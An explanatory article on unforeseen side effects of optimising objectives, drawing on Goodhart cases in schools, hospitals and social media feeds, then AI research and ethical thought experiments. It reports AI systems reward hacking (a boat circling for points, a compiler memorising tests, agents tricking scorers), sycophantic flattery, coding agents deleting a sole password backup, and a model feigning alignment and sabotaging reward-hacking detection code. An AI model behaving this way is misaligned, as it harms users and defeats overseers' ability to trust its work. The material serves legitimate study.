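# Unforeseen side effects of optimising a specified set of values, and why people struggle to predict them

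## What is a side effect of optimising a set of values?

A side effect of optimising a set of values is a consequence that the statement of those values does not mention. Someone writes down what they care about, or a machine learns an approximation of it from examples, and then a person, an organisation or a computer program looks for the option that scores best against that statement. That option usually brings other changes. Most are harmless, but the people behind the statement would have rejected some of them at once if anyone had described them beforehand. Researchers in AI safety study the problem because they build systems that search very widely. Factory managers, school inspectors and legislators also run into it, and moral philosophers face a related problem whenever they follow a principle to its conclusion.

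### The basic terms

Suppose a household robot's job is to clean. Its owners care about clean floors, but also about their furniture, their dog, being able to find their keys, and having friends round in muddy shoes. Their true values are everything they care about, whether or not anyone has written it down. The robot is scored only on how few visible patches of dirt a camera counts. That score is its objective, meaning whatever its designers tell or train it to pursue. An objective can be one number or a long list of values with a weight on each. The dirt count is also a proxy, because it stands in for the owners' true values and matches them only in part.

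An optimiser is any process, human or machine, that searches among options for those that score highest on an objective. Optimisation pressure is how widely and how hard it searches. A robot that picks the better of two preset routes applies very little pressure, while one that tries millions of movement sequences applies a lot.

Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. A reward function assigns the score, and the robot gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, gives the example of a robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. These rewards are the robot's only information about what mugs are worth.

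The same vocabulary applies when a person types a request to a chatbot. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as a proxy for what the user intends. The intention includes options the user has already considered and rejected, with reasons, but the user leaves most of this out of the prompt.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more of the office, so a designer might choose bleach consumption as a proxy for success. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach consumption was a good measure when robots used bleach only to clean, but the reward gives the robot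 a reason to use it in other ways.

### Three kinds of unwanted consequence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also introduced a distinction that researchers still use, between negative side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues present both as cases where a designer ends up with the wrong objective, so harm follows even if the machine learns perfectly from unlimited data. Their scheme does not cover another kind of problem, in which the values themselves have unwelcome implications.

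A negative side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out. Suppose a robot gets ten points for cleaning a floor and loses a hundredth of a point for every second it takes. A vase stands on its shortest route across the room, and going round it would take two seconds longer, so knocking it over gains the robot two hundredths of a point. The vase is an unmentioned attribute, a feature of the world that matters to the owners but does not appear in the score. Because the objective treats a whole vase and a broken one as equal, even this small gain is enough to make the robot break it, without any malice or malfunction.

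The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent could also damage other things in the room, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. They are therefore interested in general remedies such as an impact penalty, a term in the objective that penalises the agent for changing the world, or its own options, more than necessary.

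Coding agents, AI systems that write software and operate a computer for a user, now provide everyday examples of side effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four such products to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the backup. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed them all. Qu and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the agent does the job but oversteps, without exploiting any flaw in a reward.

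In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it had permission to touch, but did so in 17.1 per cent of them when that paragraph was removed. This remedy only covers boundaries that somebody thought to name, and Qu and colleagues conclude that with the paragraph present the agent was matching text rather than inferring where the boundaries lay. Asking first also seems to help. OpenHands, which checks with the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for the three more permissive products. Ordinary task scores would not have revealed this behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found agents modifying unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks while still appearing to complete them.

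Many unmentioned consequences are no cause for concern, such as the robot's motor slightly warming the room. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, has sensible criteria for excluding them. It counts an outcome as unintended only if nobody explicitly requested it, a careful and competent agent could have finished the task without it, and it violates a normal expectation about context or safety. Trivial outcomes and harmless choices of method do not qualify.

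Unlike a side effect, reward hacking is an unexpected way of satisfying the objective itself. The cleaning robot could switch off its camera so that it sees no dirt, or throw a rug over the dirt. If it is rewarded for each mess it clears up, it could make more messes. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and treat "specification gaming" as another name for it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses "reward hacking" only for what happens in training, and studies specification gaming in systems already in use.

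In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and one bin. The true aim is to carry the dirt to the bin, but a sensor scores the room by counting the squares that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Osei first compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on with a rug, and it scored 24.0 on the sensor without delivering any dirt. The other carried dirt to the bin, and it scored 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 patches. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor score alone, in one fixed layout. It finished with 23 points, having laid two rugs and put no dirt in the bin.

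Osei's repair was to charge the agent for laying a rug, and for ending a run with dirt still in its grip. The retrained agent laid no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. In this small world the charge is an exact measure of the cheating:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + charges incurred

Every patch that stops looking dirty has gone into the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's grip. This identity follows from the definitions, although Osei's numerical check of it contains an error. Both agents must rise from 20 points to 23, but the paper records a gain of only two for one of them. The retrained agent also had more practice and recordings of honest cleaning to learn from, so we cannot credit the penalty with all of the improvement. The fix is also less general than the equation suggests, because the equation balances only if someone can list every way of fooling the sensor.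 Osei could do this, but nobody has such a list for a real house.

A cleaning robot that breaks a vase needs a different remedy from one that covers dirt with a rug. In the first case, the owners get the clean floor they asked for but lose a vase. In the second, they don't get a clean floor. A better dirt sensor would detect the dirt under the rug but wouldn't protect the vase. An impact penalty might protect the vase, but it would hardly affect a robot that switches off its camera, because doing so disturbs almost nothing. Dharna and colleagues further divide the remedies for reward hacking. The designer has to revise what earns reward if the scoring rule is at fault, or close the loophole if the problem is in the surroundings. They acknowledge that the line between the two is fuzzy.

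Now suppose both repairs succeed, so the sensor is perfect and the robot breaks nothing. Its owners have told it, sincerely and after some thought, that the family's health comes before their pleasure whenever the two conflict. One of the children has a mild allergy, so the robot plans to get rid of the dog. This is an unwelcome implication of the owners' values. The plan follows from their ranking, which included pleasure but put it second. Engineering can't solve this, because the owners have to either change the ranking or give up the dog.

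This last kind of side effect is hard to identify. If the owners recoil, one can always say that the ranking was a clumsy statement of what they valued, which would make losing the dog another result of a poor proxy. Sometimes that is right, but people also recoil from conclusions that they later accept, so the recoil alone does not show which case they are in. If people treat every unwelcome conclusion as a drafting error, no principle can ever correct them, but if they never do, they have to give up the dog just because the ranking, as worded, implies it.

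Any of the three can take the form of an unforeseen maximum, an option that scores higher on the objective than any option the objective's author considered, but is bad by the true values. The term comes from *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), in which Soares imagines giving a machine far more capable than people the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares argues that even if the best plan anyone has imagined looks excellent, nobody can guarantee that they have imagined every possible plan.

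### An old worry

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. Midas can at least undo his wish, because the god who granted it lets him wash the power off in a river.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about giving machines goals that people cannot take back. He started from a draughts-playing program that learned to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Such machines also work faster than people can follow. Wiener thought an off switch would not be enough, because human control depends on feedback, and a person who cannot keep up with the machine does not know when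 to press the switch. One of his examples is a factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore argued that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a 1964 passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener added that people would have to ask such a machine the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it would arrive at the answers.

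Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, warned in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* that it is dangerous to let servants of any kind, programmed or not, choose the means to a goal. The more methods they can choose from, the greater the risk of accidents, and the master may not learn that they misread the goal until it is too late to turn back. Minsky was in effect describing optimisation pressure. Delegation of this kind is now routine. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects its models to fill in the details of vague instructions themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

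The second danger Minsky saw was the comfortable assumption that we know what we want and merely cannot express it. He argued that people are not made that way, and that someone given three wishes by a genie might well use the first to find out what to wish for. In his later revision of the epilogue, he put it more bluntly: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." He also mentioned Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots exist to protect people from themselves. The story is close to the case of the dog, although Minsky offered it as an example of machines whose goals had come to override ours.

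Why these side effects occur and why people don't foresee them are separate questions. An owner may know all about the vase and still fail to write an objective that protects it, whereas the rug trick is easy to forbid once somebody has thought of it. Theorems about what happens to attributes that an objective omits answer part of the first question. The sociologist Robert Merton was asking the second about social action as early as 1936.

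## What has happened when one measure was pushed hard?

Public services set numerical targets long before anyone trained an AI system, and researchers have measured some of the results closely. Schools and hospitals are good test cases because people later checked the reported numbers against other records.

### Test scores in Chicago

Until 1996, the Chicago public schools used a yearly multiple-choice test mainly to show teachers and parents a child's progress. A new chief executive then attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it failed to improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all the staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. These rules applied regardless of how a school got its scores, even though its own staff handled the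 answer sheets after the test, rubbing out stray pencil marks and darkening faint ones.

In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) investigated whether some school staff were cheating on pupils' tests. They examined the individual answers of pupils tested between 1993 and 2000, looking for classes whose scores leapt in one year and sank back the next, and for improbable patterns of answers, such as fifteen weak pupils all getting the same five hard questions right. Chance or good teaching can produce either sign alone, so they compared the number of classrooms that showed both with the number they would expect from coincidence. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they simulated tampering by correcting six answers for half of a class, their method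 detected it less than 60 per cent of the time.

In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that ruled out tampering by teachers. The classes where they most suspected cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3, but on the retest their gain was only 12.6 points. Classes with large gains and ordinary-looking answers kept all of their reading gains and most of their mathematics gains.

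Suspected cheating also rose where the incentive to cheat was strongest. In classes well below the average, each of the two new policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Average and stronger classes, which were at little risk from probation, showed no increase. The rise occurred even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

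Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* quotes Levitt as saying that neither side in the debate over high-stakes testing had raised the possibility of outright cheating. Opponents worried that teachers would teach to the test or drop other subjects. Yet Chicago's school system had already met the problem a decade before the reform. Jacob and Levitt cite a 1985 investigation of 23 Chicago schools suspected of cheating, whose pupils did much worse than those of comparison schools when they retook the test under tighter control.

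Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating accounted for no more than 10 per cent of Chicago's test-score gains between 1993 and 1999, according to the Chicago Reporter. Other causes could include real learning and practice at taking tests. The two economists think ordinary safeguards could stop most tampering cheaply. They are less hopeful about gaming in general, because other researchers had caught schools feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during the testing period. They suspect that nobody could anticipate all the ways of gaming such a scheme.

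### Why effort moves towards what is measured

A teacher who changes students' answers on a test is reward hacking, because the score goes up without the students learning more. But a bonus for test scores can do harm even when the teacher is honest. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of how this happens, in which workers have several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

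Suppose a teacher divides her preparation time between arithmetic, which the test covers, and essay writing, which it does not. Pupils benefit from each subject in proportion to the square root of the hours she gives it, so the first few hours do the most good. On a flat salary she is willing to put in eight hours a week, and she splits them evenly as the school asks:

benefit = √4 + √4 = 4

The school now offers a bonus for arithmetic results. An hour on either subject tires her equally, but only arithmetic pays, so she moves all her time there. The bonus also persuades her to work a ninth hour:

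benefit = √9 + √0 = 3

Arithmetic has improved by half, from 2 to 3, and the teacher is working harder, but her pupils are a quarter worse off. Anyone who looked only at the test results would think the bonus had worked.

A smaller bonus would not help here, because the two tasks are otherwise equally tiring and even a small bonus is enough to make the teacher choose the one it rewards. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be better than a bonus when an employer cannot measure an important part of the job. The example exaggerates the problem, though, by assuming that the teacher does not mind which subject her pupils learn. A teacher who does mind will keep teaching some essay writing under a modest bonus and drop it only under a large one, so for her the size of the bonus matters.

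Measuring the essays too may not solve the problem, because the available measures of complicated work are often poor, and paying for a poor measure encourages people to work on the measure. Bevan and Hood (2006) summarise the result in *What's Measured Is What Matters*: neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion of the outcome. They then looked at a health service that had tried both.

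### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the government published a star rating for each English health trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services in the National Health Service). The rating combined about 50 targets into one score, giving most weight to a few, such as waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with them.

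Reported performance in England improved sharply. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments; by the spring of 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission to hospital, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Ambulance trusts had been instructed since 1996 to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before this target counted towards a star rating, some trusts managed only 40 per cent. By the end of the first year in which it counted, even the worst managed nearly 70 per cent.

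Some of the harm fell on patients the targets did not cover. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an underestimate. This is the same kind of side effect as the broken vase, because the hospital did see new patients sooner.

Other responses were closer to hiding the problem. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and in the suspicious records the number of calls rose to a spike at eight minutes and then dropped. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and staff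 met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

People had known about the general problem for decades. Economists had described Soviet factory managers neglecting quality to meet production quotas in the 1950s, and Charles Goodhart had stated his law after British governments tried to steer the economy by the money supply. But the particular tricks still surprised officials. Until a voter told him during the 2005 election campaign, the prime minister, Tony Blair, apparently had no idea that many surgeries would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because family doctors had a target of seeing patients within that time.

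Nobody was looking systematically for the gaming. The government relied on figures from the organisations it was rating, and evidence of gaming came out piecemeal through inspections, spot checks, a parliamentary committee and the hospital's own incident forms. Bevan and Hood recommend proper audits of the data, unannounced visits and less predictable measures, which they expect to reduce gaming but not end it.

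They also say that they cannot tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine, but the patient surveys they cite give some indication. In 2002–03, 69 per cent of patients said they had spent less than four hours in accident and emergency. In 2004–05, 77 per cent did, but the official figure was 96 per cent. The surveys suggest that the service got faster, but not as fast as the government believed. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom the London School of Economics (LSE) quotes, was sure the targets worked and wrote that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The targets could have achieved this and still seriously harmed patients they left out, such as the eye patients.

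### Engagement on social media

In schools and hospitals, the people under pressure could see what the measure left out, but on social media a ranking program does most of the optimising. In 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for two minutes, and used those predictions to fill the user's feed. Engagement is a proxy for what people want to read, and it does not record whether someone replied out of interest or anger.

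Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the proxy against what users said. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the program had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Because most users had picked the accounts in the second feed themselves, the comparison helps to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of following angry people.

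The tweets the program selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Asked which tweets they wanted more of, users slightly preferred the program's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. Engagement therefore matched most of what users wanted tolerably well, but it was a bad guide for politics, where anger also produces replies.

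Milli and colleagues published their predictions before collecting the data, so their study is a rare record of what experts could and could not foresee. They correctly expected more emotion, partisanship and hostility, and worse feelings about opponents. They also expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they reasonably assumed that a company would keep whichever program brought people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

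The researchers then built a third feed by ranking the same twenty or so tweets by what each user said they wanted. This feed was calmer and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Replacing the proxy with users' stated wishes had removed one side effect and possibly introduced another, a feed that favours the user's own side. With only about twenty tweets to rank, the researchers could not tell whether a larger pool would have included civil tweets from the other side that users were happy to see.

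Later studies also suggest that feeds favour provocation over what users say they value, but findings on the political effects differ. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that compared the feeds of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, with their answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 basic values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that agreed with them. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned X users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects from turning the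 algorithm off, so the effects seem to depend on the platform.

A platform may be able to make its feed calmer without making it less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network with a left-leaning membership, in which limiting the influence of a few extreme users reduced the toxic material people saw. Their experience of the platform stayed about as good, and in some respects improved.

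### The chatbot that agreed too much

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that collecting points would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave deliberately flawed rewards to agents of different strengths. The stronger agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of ability.

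Those examples came from games and simulations, but in April 2025 a similar mistake reached ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. An update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

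OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and the buttons record only their immediate reaction, not whether the answer served them well afterwards. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account adds that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI calls this an early assessment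 and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the checks before release tested for it. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to these testers' concerns.

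The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and let testers' judgements block a launch even when the measurements look good.

The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. A team that trains on one measure and checks the result with a similar one will tend to confirm its own mistake. Much the same thing happened in England, where the government judged its waiting-time targets by the trusts' own figures. In both cases the warning came from people who had looked directly at what the measures were meant to track.

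### When a reward spreads beyond its setting

The harm in these cases came from the behaviour that the objective rewarded. Training can also spread a habit to settings where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared in metaphors, and their use grew with successive models. No test had detected this. The company noticed because users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

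ChatGPT users could at that time choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that the reward it had used to train this personality, which was meant to encourage playful language, had unintentionally favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the sets of training tasks, answers with a goblin or gremlin scored higher than answers to the same problem without one.

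The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit then grew because some of the model's own answers became examples for later training, which reinforced the quirk a little each time. The company retired the personality, withdrew the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product.

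In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that harmful behaviour can spread as well as vocabulary. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. They first gave the model documents describing some of the cheats, such as making a program exit early with a signal that made the tests register success. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It feigned agreement with its developers' aims, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12 per cent of the time.

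Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated just as much but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. One explanation is that the model had been learning from its cheating what sort of system it was, and that permission changed what it learned. The study is strong evidence that realistic training tasks can cause misbehaviour to spread in this way, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens by itself, since the researchers had supplied the cheats and selected the vulnerable tasks.

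### Passing the tests

Researchers can now measure the gap between an objective and its purpose most easily in programming, because an automated test either passes or fails. As AI agents write more code than anyone can read, developers increasingly rely on these tests to check whether a program works, and the agents try to pass them.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating system. Each came with a written description and a set of visible tests that checked features separately. The researchers kept back a second set that used the same features together, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping the results and filtering them one at a time, while a hidden test asks for all three at once. The description required this as well, so an honest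 solution should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied. For each tenfold increase in program size, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points among the worst tenth of runs. In the worst case among the largest tasks, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent that had to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) produced 2,900 lines that only looked up memorised test inputs. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse.

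The memorising compiler was clearly cheating, but a good deal of the average gap between visible and hidden test results is probably honest failure. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking in programming, points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. A programmer who builds each feature separately and never gets them to work together may just be a bad programmer. That would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps in Zhao and colleagues' results, the opposite of what Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found with their flawed rewards. Both findings can be right, because a stronger agent is better at finding exploits and also better at doing the job properly. Which ability matters more will depend on whether the task makes it easier to find an exploit or to do the job.

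Gaming also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to eWeek (2026), METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts involving cheating as failures, and over 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its own test, if it counted them as successes.

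### What catalogues of failures leave out

Most discussions of this subject draw on collections of striking examples. The best known is *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list begun by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. It includes only cases that are clearly hacks, not merely poor solutions. Nobody keeps a matching list of the many rewards that worked as intended. Such collections can therefore show that a kind of failure happens and how varied it is, but not how often a typical objective goes wrong.

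A catalogue is also biased in the other direction, because it can contain only failures that somebody noticed, and collectors are likely to find the absurd cases and miss the subtle ones. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was on fire and not racing. But a teacher who carefully corrects three answers for a quarter of the class leaves almost no trace. Jacob and Levitt's method caught that amount of tampering only 4 per cent of the time, even when the cheating was done in the clumsiest way.

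The institutional studies are more useful for judging frequency because they also counted the cases where nothing went wrong. Most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of tampering. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, evidence of gaming turned up in between 7 and 33 per cent of health organisations. These rates are high enough to matter but low enough that a target can still do a lot of good, as the shorter hospital waits suggest. They also describe people, many of whom cared about pupils or patients and would not do everything the target rewarded, and a machine has that restraint only if it learned it in training.

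Most of the recorded AI cases did little damage, and developers fixed them by changing a reward, closing a loophole or restoring an earlier version. Sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users was more serious, and OpenAI itself said it could harm people's mental health. METR's June progress report (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Two months later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into a security evaluation that had ended in a real hacking incident. The agents had spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats.

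## What follows when an ethical theory is carried out to the letter?

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a thought experiment to argue that none of the ethical theories it examines would make a safe objective. Moral philosophers have spent more than two thousand years trying to give complete accounts of what is good, which the thumbs-up button and the eight-minute ambulance target were never meant to be, and correcting one another's attempts. If the argument is right, objectives can go wrong even when people choose them carefully.

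Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that appears and announces it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time, without exceptions or amendments. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders exactly and, in one story, polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

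The genie is so powerful that it can use methods nobody would expect, and it applies the stated principles literally, without any common sense about their purpose. Some critics doubt that such a capable machine could misunderstand its makers so badly, but the cases also test what the principles themselves imply, whoever carries them out.

Philosophers usually test an ethical theory by imagining an unusual situation and working out what the theory implies there. Supporters of the theory can often dismiss the result because the situation will never arise. But a powerful optimiser might create the situation if doing so scored well under the theory. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher suggests this may be a reason to take far-fetched cases more seriously in AI than elsewhere. He leaves the question open, since critics think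 such cases have too little to do with how people develop AI.

### Maximising pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally. Before a genie can act on it, someone has to define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm take one definition from neuroscience, in which a sensation is not pleasant in itself, but "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add a gloss of pleasure to it. The genie could then alter everyone's brain to add that gloss to one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground, and would not need to provide good food or company. If the definition covered any reward signal, including a digital one, the genie could produce even more pleasure by filling its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at maximum.

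These outcomes leave out how people get their pleasure and what they take pleasure in. Philosophers had already made this point without imagining genies. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart discussed experiments in which rats pressed a lever, sometimes for hours, to stimulate electrodes in their brains, and neglected their food. He imagined a man who does his full share of work and then spends his evenings at a similar switch with no bad after-effects, which removes a hedonist's usual reasons for disapproving. Smart thought a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory, though he plainly found the prospect unattractive.

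A year later, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would believe it was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just experience doing them. If they are right to refuse, pleasant experience cannot be the only thing that matters.

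Adding up pleasure across people causes a different problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a population of very happy people with a far larger one whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose each life in the first population is worth 100 units of well-being and each life in the second is worth one:

10 billion people × 100 = 1 trillion

2 trillion people × 1 = 2 trillion

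Anyone who wants the greatest total must prefer the second population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The total includes the quality of each life, but enough extra people can make up for any loss of quality. Aiming for the highest average avoids this result, but it implies that adding people with excellent lives makes the world worse if they are slightly less happy than everyone else.

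### Minimising suffering

Karl Popper suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness, a view that became known as negative utilitarianism. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die. The weapon would prevent that suffering, so the theory makes using it the ruler's duty. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie reaches the same result, because without humans there can be no human suffering. The principle gives no weight to the happiness people would have had, or to their wish to go on living.

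Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, is at least as vulnerable to the problem. That theory implies that someone should kill everybody if they could replace them with beings who have even slightly more well-being in total. The table below illustrates this with invented amounts of future happiness and suffering.

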